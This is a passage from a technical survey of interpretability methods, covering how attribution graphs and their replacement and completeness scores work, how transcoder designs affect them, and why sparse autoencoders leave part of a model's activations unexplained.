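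These counts are not directly comparable with the 200 neurons in Llama. Korznikov and colleagues fitted each circuit to one prompt and one next word, whereas Arora and colleagues tested theirs on new sentences. The sparse model also has only 40 MLP neurons active at each token, so a dozen is a larger share of the activity than it would be in an ordinary network. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 at the same loss requires MLP layers about 2.3 times as wide. Their sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model with the same loss.

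## How much of a whole computation attribution graphs capture

A circuit averaged over many prompts can miss the latents that decide a particular answer, as happened in the name-completion task. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues developed at Anthropic in 2025, starts from one prompt and one output token. It follows the computation back from that token through every active latent and records how much of it comes from reconstruction errors. The resulting attribution graph has two scores that measure how much of the computation runs through latents.

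### Building a graph for one prompt

The method needs a dictionary for every MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues mainly used cross-layer transcoders, although per-layer transcoders or plain neurons also work. They proceed in five steps:

1. Replace the output of each MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction. This gives the replacement model. It keeps the original attention heads, but its later layers work on reconstructions, so an error in one layer affects the next.
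2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each earlier token. Also record the factors by which the model rescales (normalises) the residual stream before a layer reads it. Freeze both at these values.
3. At every layer and token, add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the reconstruction. These fixed vectors are the error nodes.
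4. Calculate how much each token, active latent and error node contributes directly to every later latent and to the output logits.
5. Prune the nodes and connections that matter least.

The first three steps produce the local replacement model. On the chosen prompt, its activations and outputs match the original model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the errors differ between inputs. The match is also no evidence that the dictionary is good. If every latent were stuck at zero, the error nodes would supply the whole output of every MLP layer and the match would still be exact. How much the latents capture depends on how much of that output the error nodes supply.

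Freezing attention and normalisation makes the fourth step simple, because the only nonlinearity left is each latent's threshold. As in Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder circuits, a latent's direct contribution to a later one is the earlier latent's value times the strength of the connection between them. Here that strength includes paths through the frozen heads as well as the residual stream. A latent's input before its threshold is the sum of the contributions it receives. Tokens and error nodes contribute in the same way, but error nodes have no inputs, so contributions cannot be traced back past them.

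*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One path leads from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". Another leads directly from the Dallas latents to "Austin". The model therefore seems to compute the state and use a shortcut at the same time.

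### Influence and the two scores

Most of an early latent's effect passes through other latents, so its direct contributions do not show how much it matters. To add up the indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every contribution and divide it by the total arriving at the same node. The entry $A_{ts}$ of the resulting matrix is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. Shares multiply along a path, and the matrix power $A^k$ sums over all paths of $k$ steps, so the influence over paths of every length is

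$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Two scores follow from $B$. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write them out for a single output logit $o$. The replacement score is the share of influence on the logit that starts at the prompt's tokens and never passes through an error node:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{oe}.$$

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that comes from tokens and latents and not from errors. Completeness is the average of $f_v$ over all latents and the logit, weighted by each node's influence on the logit:

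$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{ov} f_v}{\sum_v B_{ov}},$$

where the logit itself has a weight of 1.

A hypothetical chain has two latents, F1 and F2. F1 gets all of its input from a token. F2 gets 0.75 of its input from F1 and 0.25 from an error node, and the logit gets 0.8 of its input from F2 and 0.2 from an error node.

| Node | Influence on the logit | Share of input free of error |
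|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 0.80 |
| F2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | 1.00 |

The only path from the token to the logit has a strength of $1 \times 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.60$, which is the replacement score. The other 0.40 comes from the two error nodes, at 0.20 each. Completeness is $(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6)/(1 + 0.8 + 0.6) = 2.0/2.4$, or about 0.83.

Completeness is higher than replacement because it gives partial credit to nodes that get some of their input from error. The error entering at F2 lowers only F2's share of the completeness score, but it removes a quarter of everything that reaches the logit through F2 from the replacement score. The gap widens as paths get longer. If every node gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from error, completeness is 0.90 for a chain of any length, while replacement is 0.81 for a path of two steps and 0.48 for a path of seven.

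Both scores use absolute values, which can make an error look less important than it is. Suppose a latent receives +5 from one latent, −4 from another and +0.5 from an error node. The absolute values add up to 9.5, and the error makes up about 5% of that. But the signed sum is 1.5, and without the error it would be 1.0, a third lower. If the latent's threshold were 1.2, removing the error would switch it off. A graph can therefore have a high completeness score even if the model would behave differently without the errors.

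### Scores, pruning and what researchers could read

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest dictionary for the research model had 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

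Their strictest test ran the full replacement model, with no error nodes and no frozen attention. The research model's replacement picked the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, a condition that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, omits when it cites the figure. This filter removes the easiest tokens, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

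The scores are more lenient, because the error nodes keep every latent at its true value and the calculation only asks where its input came from. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the two kinds of transcoder scored as follows:

| Dictionary (10 million latents) | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
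| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

On average across a larger set of prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also brought the biggest improvement, while each further increase in the number of latents helped less.

The completeness scores are nearly equal, so the cross-layer transcoder hardly reduces the error at a typical step. It mainly reduces the number of steps. On a different prompt, an analogy between countries and capitals, the average path from token to logit had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, about 0.60 is left after 2.3 steps, and if each keeps 78%, about 0.40 is left after 3.7. These figures are close to the replacement scores for the "telephone" prompt, but this is only a rough check because it combines data from two prompts.

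Whether shorter paths are an improvement depends on what they leave out. In the analogy, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with latents in the first layer. This removes repetition and makes the graph easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph could not show. If the model does work that way, the cross-layer graph is less faithful to it despite scoring better.

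Full graphs are too big to read, with up to millions of connections even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep those that together account for 80% of it. They then prune the connections in a similar way, with a cutoff of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the connections. To measure the cost, they count whatever they removed as error. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, the trade-off looked like this:

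| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. For publication, the researchers merge nodes with similar roles into supernodes and draw a diagram of the most interesting ones. They deliberately do not score these diagrams, which leave out dull but necessary parts, such as latents that indicate the prompt is a maths problem. A score of 0.70 for a pruned graph therefore does not apply to the published diagram.

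Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. This figure is a judgement, and it describes how often the method helps rather than how much of a computation it explains. They write that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Comparing scores across dictionaries and models

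Zhuo and colleagues tried to improve the scores by changing which latents a cross-layer transcoder activates. An ordinary TopK version activates the same number in every layer, although some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. Their version, Cross-Layer TopK, ranks the latents of all layers together and activates the highest-ranked ones wherever they are. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 36 layers, it spent 12 to 14 latents per token on most of the middle layers and about one on the last. They compared four designs on the same 100 prompts:

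| Design | Active latents per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, same number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK over a batch of tokens and all layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK had the highest scores on both measures, and its replacement score was 0.04 higher than ordinary TopK's at equal sparsity. The JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents, which gives influence more routes that avoid the errors. Researchers can therefore raise the score by activating more latents, but this makes the graph harder to read, so scores are best compared at equal sparsity.

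Better reconstruction can also fail to raise the score. In a 2025 report on replications by several organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers gave each per-layer transcoder for GPT-2 an extra linear connection from its input to its output. This lowered the reconstruction error but generally not the share of influence that ran through errors, probably because the extra connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. They then fine-tuned one of these transcoders to make the replacement model's predictions more like GPT-2's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

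Comparisons between models are even less reliable. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These scores are well above those for Qwen, but they do not show that researchers understand the smaller models better, because errors have fewer chances to enter in a model with fewer layers, and the dictionaries differ in size, sparsity and training.

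The scores also depend on the choice of prompts. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts in which the next word was rare and had not appeared earlier, and Qwen predicted it correctly but without near-certainty. Easier prompts might well give different scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) scored graphs for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and found that both scores rose with the number of turns. They may have risen because tokens account for a smaller share of the influence in longer texts, or because the computation spreads over more latents. Neither would mean that the graphs explain longer conversations better.

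### Graph influence and real ablations

The scores describe the local replacement model. To test whether influence in the graph predicts effects in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each removal changed the model's predictions. A latent's influence on the output predicted this change better than its direct contribution did, and much better than its activation did. They also compared one latent's influence on another with how much the second changed when they ablated the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the effects were in the same order as the graph's influence scores.

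This is good evidence that the graphs identify important connections, but part of the agreement follows from the design of the test. Suppose that in a graph, latent A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. With attention frozen, A's effect on B is a fixed linear quantity, calculated from the same weights in both the graph and the experiment, so removing A will almost certainly lower B as predicted. The informative result is whether C and the word also change as predicted. The correlation of 0.72 mixes direct effects with these knock-on effects, so the correlation for knock-on effects alone could be lower. A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right.

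*DifFRACT* (2026) applies a related test to per-layer transcoders in an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell], and reports agreement comparable to Anthropic's. Graph influence therefore has predictive value beyond one language model, although the test covered graphs chosen for case studies.

The effect on the model's answer is a more independent check, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues give it the most weight. In the Dallas example, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Addition allows a stricter test because one can predict which wrong answer an intervention should produce. Asked for 36 + 59, Haiku uses separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed latents for numbers ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the last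 digits had been 9 and 9. But when they suppressed latents for numbers ending in 9, the answer was 91, whereas last digits of 6 and 6 would give 92.

Removing latents was often not enough to change an answer, so Ameisen and colleagues set them to a negative multiple of their normal value. They suspect this extra strength is necessary because the latents capture only part of the mechanism. They also usually reported the layer at which the intervention had the largest effect. The case studies are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effects in the graph than for their size.

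In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to a latent's value in both the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal size that point 37 degrees apart would give these figures.

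The mismatch grew from layer to layer. The direction of the change became gradually less accurate, while its size could become completely wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Frozen normalisation may cause the size errors, because the original model rescales the residual stream after a change and the local replacement model does not. Error nodes cannot correct the mismatch, because they keep the values they had on the unchanged prompt. The local replacement model is therefore exact when nothing changes, fairly accurate for effects a few layers away, and much less accurate for effects across many layers.

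### A perfect score with a missing step

Even a dictionary that makes no errors can give a misleading graph. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) show this with a small Boolean model whose weights they set by hand, so they knew the true mechanism. The model has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Its first layer detects whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$. Its second layer detects whether both pairs differ.

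The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any latents in the second. Its first-layer latents formed a lookup table, in which four latents each activated for one of the four input combinations that make the answer true and wrote the result directly to both layers. With no reconstruction error, the replacement and completeness scores would both be 1, but the graph would omit the step in which the model combines its intermediate results. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model kept that step.

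Lange and colleagues trace the problem to the sparsity penalty, which rises little when an already active latent writes to more layers. The usual penalty for a JumpReLU transcoder depends on the length of all the latent's decoder vectors joined together, so writing to four layers with equal strength only doubles that length compared with writing to one. Activating a new latent in each layer would usually increase the penalty more.

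It is harder to tell whether this happens in real language models. In Gemma 2 2B, Lange and colleagues found that nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, whereas all layers contributed at similar rates in per-layer graphs. They also examined how the model recites a list of verbs that ends with "sell" in a standard software licence. The per-layer graph included general latents for lists of present-tense verbs, but the cross-layer graph had no equivalent and looked like pure memorisation.

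Suppressing the general latents changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers invented. This suggests that the model does use a general mechanism. However, Lange and colleagues caution that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the cross-layer graph could be the right one. The two dictionaries also came from different teams, and some of the disagreement may reflect how each was trained.

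### What the graphs leave out

Neither score measures what the graph leaves out by freezing attention. The graph shows what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head read from the source token. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, language models commonly complete the pattern with induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku's graph for this prompt leads straight from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". Even if every connection in it were free of error, the graph would not explain how the model found the right name.

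The same problem affects multiple-choice questions. When Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, and the correct option was B, the graph traced the answer to latents that respond to text following the label "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers searched manually and found three latents that are active on correct options, and interventions confirmed that these are crucial. Their account of how attention uses these latents is still partly conjecture.

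In principle, one can also trace attention in terms of latents. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on the product of what is present at both, so the natural unit is a pair of latents, one at each token. With 100 active latents per token, there are 10,000 such pairs for each head and each pair of tokens. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath note that researchers have since extended attribution graphs to attention, but the scores reported above come from graphs that treat attention as fixed.

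Attribution graphs also omit latents that are inactive on the prompt, even when their inactivity affects the answer. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active by default and suppressed by latents for familiar names. When someone asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" latents are inactive, so the graph leaves them out, even though the model might decline to answer if they were active. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such a comparison works when researchers already suspect what to vary. Otherwise, they have to find the relevant latent among tens of millions of inactive ones.

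Reconstruction errors lower the scores, unlike these two omissions. In an extreme case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled letters and capitals, which the model refused. Latents related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of this kind. Such a failure can't be detected from scores averaged over ordinary text, so anyone who relies on a graph for an unusual prompt needs the score for that prompt.

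## Why part of the activity stays unexplained

Reconstruction errors appear in sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs as uninterpreted nodes, and removing the error nodes for the residual stream can destroy a model's performance on a task. Experiments since 2024 suggest that small dictionary size is only one of several causes of these errors, so larger dictionaries alone may not eliminate them.

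### A floor under the error

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the error that remained after training. With $n$ latents in the dictionary and $k$ active on each token, the fitted FVU is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\,\ln k\,\ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}.$$

The first term is a power law in the number of latents, so each doubling of the dictionary shrinks it by the same proportion. The second term does not depend on the number of latents at all. With 32 active latents, the formula gives these values:

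| Latents | Part that shrinks | Constant part | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 million | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Halving the part of the unexplained variance that shrinks as the dictionary grows takes about 70 times as many latents. Even an infinite dictionary would leave a constant fifth of the variance unexplained, and activating 128 latents instead of 32 lowers that constant only to 0.18. Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant, but including one made their formula fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, which no dictionary of sparse directions could capture. The constant is an extrapolation, because their largest dictionary had 16 million latents.

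The size of the unexplained part also depends on which variance one counts. In the middle layers of many models, a few coordinates take enormous values, often on only a few tokens. These massive activations can put nearly all the variance along one direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, separate this direction from the rest. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

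$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{along}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}.$$

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct the dominant direction in a model's activations almost perfectly. Because that direction holds most of the variance, an SAE can have a high total score even if it misses much of the variance in other directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models Delisle and Tan tested, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12–33% of this remaining variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues rescaled all activations to the same length before training, which should limit the problem in their figures.

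### How much of the error is linear

SAE errors are surprisingly predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied hundreds of existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of them and tested the predictions on the rest. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which SAEs reconstruct more easily.

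One regression predicts the squared length of the error from the activation:

$$a \cdot h \approx \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2.$$

A linear readout of a model's activation can predict which tokens a sparse autoencoder (SAE) will reconstruct badly. Engels and colleagues report that this readout accounts for 70–95% of the variation in the size of the SAE's error (its $R^2$), although the predictions were worse in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the number of active latents, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

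The other regression uses a matrix $B$ to predict the error vector itself:

$$B h \approx h - \hat h.$$

A matrix predicted the SAEs' errors with an $R^2$ of 15% to 72%. The $R^2$ was lower for dictionaries with more latents or more active latents. Adding the matrix's output to the reconstruction would correct the errors it can predict, without any new latents.

An error is linear in this sense if, for example, the dictionary lacks a direction. In the earlier example, where the activation is $(3, 4, 0.5)$ and the dictionary misses the third coordinate, the error is $(0, 0, 0.5)$. A matrix that keeps only the third coordinate predicts the error exactly, whatever the activation. A latent with a threshold of 0.5, however, outputs 0 for values of 0.2 and 0.4 but reproduces a value of 2.0, so the errors are 0.2, 0.4 and 0, which no linear function of the value can produce.

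To measure what neither the SAE nor the matrix explains, Engels and colleagues define the nonlinear FVU:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h - Bh \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2} \approx \text{FVU} \times (1 - R^2).$$

Suppose a dictionary has an FVU of 0.30 and the matrix predicts half of its error. The nonlinear FVU is then 0.15. If a larger dictionary has an FVU of 0.25 and the matrix predicts 40% of its error, the nonlinear FVU is still 0.15, so the larger dictionary has removed only linearly predictable error.

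Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear FVU was roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes, as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. In other layers it fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though few dictionaries were available there. Allowing more active latents also reduced it.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they extended both trends to larger dictionaries and divided the error into three parts:

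- Absent features are the part that keeps shrinking as the dictionary grows.
- Linear error is the part that a matrix could predict but that would remain, on the fitted curve, however large the dictionary became.
- Nonlinear error is the part that neither the dictionary nor the matrix can reproduce.

The split between error from absent features and linear error depends on the extrapolation. If the curve kept falling below the fitted constant, some of what now counts as linear error would actually come from absent features.

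Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on a token by a fixed number predicts a larger SAE's squared error on that token well, though less accurately as the difference in size grows. As SAEs got larger, most of the reduction in error came from its linear part, while the length of the nonlinear part hardly changed.

### Whether the two parts differ in kind

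Regression can split any error into a linear and a nonlinear part, so Engels and colleagues tested whether the two parts behave differently. They again tried to predict squared length from the activation, but for each part separately. This roughly tests whether a part is a sum of sparse features. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength, 2 for one and 3 for the other. A readout that weights them by 2 and 3 gives 4 when only the weaker is present, 9 when only the stronger is, and 13 when both are, which matches the squared length. The prediction was noticeably worse for the nonlinear part, so that part looks less like a sum of ordinary features than the linear part does.

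They also trained a new SAE on each part of one dictionary's error, choosing a dictionary for which the two parts were about equally large. The SAE for the nonlinear part left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small. The nonlinear part is unlikely to be pure noise, since an SAE can reconstruct about 41% of its variance.

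The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions, so an account of the model that leaves it out is incomplete. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part.

Their explanation starts from a weaker version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the activation is a sum of sparse features plus a remainder $r$ that is not sparse. If the dictionary has learned some of these features, imperfectly, then the error is

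$$h - \hat h = \sum_{\text{absent}} f_j w_j + \sum_{\text{learned}} \left(f_j w_j - z_j d_j\right) + r.$$

They call the middle sum introduced error, which arises when the SAE gets the strength or direction of a learned feature wrong. They propose that the linear part consists mostly of absent features and the remainder $r$, while the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error.

To test this, they treated one SAE's reconstructions as real activations, so that they knew every feature. They passed these back through the SAE with some latents removed, and added noise either to the input, to imitate $r$, or to the output, to imitate introduced error. The regression method estimated both well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 between the estimates and the added noise. But it failed on artificial activations built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, where the apparent nonlinear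 error changed as they removed features, even without noise.

A matrix can recover the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has not learned only if it can separate them from the ones the SAE has learned. When features overlap and greatly outnumber dimensions, some of the unlearned ones will look nonlinear. The size of the nonlinear error has been measured, but the claim that the SAE itself introduces most of it is still a hypothesis.

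### Rare features and unsuitable training texts

The best-supported cause is that the SAE hasn't learned some of the network's features. Missing a feature that appears with strength 2 on one token in a million adds only 0.000004 to the average squared error, so an SAE with a limited number of latents reduces its error more by refining a common feature than by learning this one. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, which can list all the boroughs of London, although the SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them.

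Training an SAE on a narrower range of text can help it explain more of the activity without a larger dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of only medical questions and answers, and compared them with general-purpose SAEs of the same size from Gemma Scope. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance and preserved more of the model's performance. They included latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while some of the general-purpose latents active on similar text stood for words such as "often" and "get".

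The remaining error was smaller and less linear, as expected if the medical SAEs had learned features that the general ones lacked. However, O'Neill and colleagues had put all the questions into a uniform format, and part of the gain may come from fitting that format. An SAE that reconstructs exam questions well may also do much worse on other text, in which case specialisation reduces the unexplained part in one subject but increases it in others.

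The text an SAE is trained on can determine whether it has features for an important behaviour. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kissane and colleagues, in which SAEs trained on ordinary text had no features for a chat model's refusals, but SAEs trained on chats did.

### Encoders and shrinkage

As in the earlier example of three directions in a plane, the encoder can leave activity unexplained even when the dictionary is right. Shi and colleagues explain that, in theory, a single linear map can read back every combination of active features only if the layer's width is nearly quadratic in the number of features, whereas methods that search for the best sparse combination can succeed with a width roughly proportional to that number. An SAE's encoder chooses features in one step, with a linear map and a threshold, so it may miss combinations that a search would find.

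Engels and colleagues therefore kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit. This method picks the latent that best matches the unexplained part of the activation, adjusts the values of all the latents chosen so far, and repeats until it has used as many latents as the original encoder. Gradient pursuit reduced the FVU by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear FVU.

A poor encoder therefore accounts for little of the nonlinear error in these dictionaries. It could still have led to worse directions, because the SAE learned its encoder and directions together. Pursuit also selects directions one at a time, so it can miss the best combination.

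Shrinkage of the latents' values explains even less of the unexplained activity in recent SAEs. Gao and colleagues kept the active latents and their directions fixed and searched for better values. The better values were higher on average in ReLU SAEs, as expected from the L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs. Even with this correction, ReLU SAEs reconstructed less accurately than TopK SAEs, so the penalty also affects which latents and directions the SAE learns.

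Engels and colleagues found that the Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but this may not be shrinkage. If the missing part is perpendicular to the reconstruction and makes up 19% of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction is $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$ times as long as the activation, even if every latent has the correct value. O'Neill and colleagues tested whether multiplying the reconstructions by a constant would improve them, and found almost no shrinkage in Gemma Scope or in their own SAEs. The error that the matrix predicts also points in a different direction from the activation, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. If the matrix were only undoing shrinkage, the similarity would be close to 1.

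### Dense structure

Part of an activation may vary on nearly every token and so be impossible to describe with a small set of latents. The linear error that seems to remain in very large dictionaries could be of this kind. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a dense channel to the SAE to carry a few directions without a sparsity constraint.

Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component, the dominant direction, from the activations, trained an SAE on the rest, and added the component back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested. One dominant direction can therefore waste much of a dictionary's capacity in an extreme case, but it does not explain most of the error in most models.

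Dense structure can also distort the latents themselves. A TopK SAE can rebuild a dominant direction from several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel. For example, adding $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ gives $(2, 0)$, but removing either of them leaves an unwanted second coordinate. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 such latents in each SAE. They made up about 1% of the latents but accounted for a disproportionate share of the damage from ablations. In four models, for the 50 latents with the largest effects, removing only the component outside the dominant direction did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

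SAEs trained from different random starts built the dominant direction from different latents. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects in one SAE had no match in another. An experimenter could easily mistake such a latent for an important feature of the model. Adding a penalty on the latents' values to the TopK objective raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. The original set of latents was therefore one of many that could reconstruct the direction equally accurately.

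Another possible explanation is that some features are curves or surfaces rather than single directions, so a few fixed directions can only approximate them. Engels and colleagues cite circular features in language models and "onion-like" ones in small recurrent networks. These examples make the explanation plausible but do not show how much of the reconstruction error it accounts for.

### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

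How much an error changes the model's predictions depends on its direction as well as its size. In 2024, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2's residual stream either with their SAE reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological because they seemed to disrupt something especially important to how the model works.

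But random points are a lenient comparison. Suppose later layers use only 10 of 100 dimensions. A random error of length 1 has, on average, a tenth of its squared length in those ten dimensions, so its length there is about 0.32. An error of the same length that lies wholly within them is about three times as long there. An SAE's error is a missing piece of an activation, so it will tend to lie in the dimensions where activations vary. This means it can do more damage than random noise without being pathological.

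Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, made the random directions more realistic by moving real activations towards artificial ones that had the same average and the same correlations between dimensions as real activations. They did not test SAE errors. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out a flaw in this design. Moving from an activation $h$ towards a target $t$ adds a multiple of $t - h$, which partly subtracts the original activation, and this subtraction has a large effect of its own.

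Lee and Heimersheim instead added the difference between two other activations, which could be real or artificial. They confirmed Gurnee's result when they compared SAE errors with ordinary random noise. SAE errors had a similar effect to the new baselines in most comparisons, and the difference in effect nearly vanished at layer 6. That difference varied considerably between layers, however, so the fairer baseline explains most of the discrepancy but perhaps not all of it. Heimersheim has since expressed less confidence in the earlier results on sensitive directions.

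An SAE error is about as damaging as a change of the same size from one real activation towards another. This is still a serious problem. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, the difference between two real activations is a combination of features, so the model is losing the kind of information it normally uses.

Training can shift an SAE's reconstruction error into directions that affect the model's output less. End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve that output, have large reconstruction errors but change the model's predictions little. Lee and Heimersheim lengthened these errors and found that the effect stayed small up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. The average distance between two activations was about 82.

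Small random changes to a real activation also affect the model's output less than similar changes to an artificial one. Heimersheim and Mendel describe real activations as lying on plateaus, where the output hardly changes until the perturbation is fairly large. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found no such plateaus around activations built by adding SAE latents together. A sum of latents can therefore lack some property of a real activation that affects how later layers respond. This is only indirect evidence about reconstructions, because the synthetic sums did not copy particular activations.

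### What the errors do in one circuit

Average damage does not show what information the errors carry. Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) examined this in Gemma 2 2B and reported preliminary results in a forum post, *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* They gave the model sentence openings such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which it had to continue with a verb that agrees with "girls". Removing the residual stream's errors did far more damage than removing those of the attention and MLP outputs, as Marks and colleagues had found in a smaller model.

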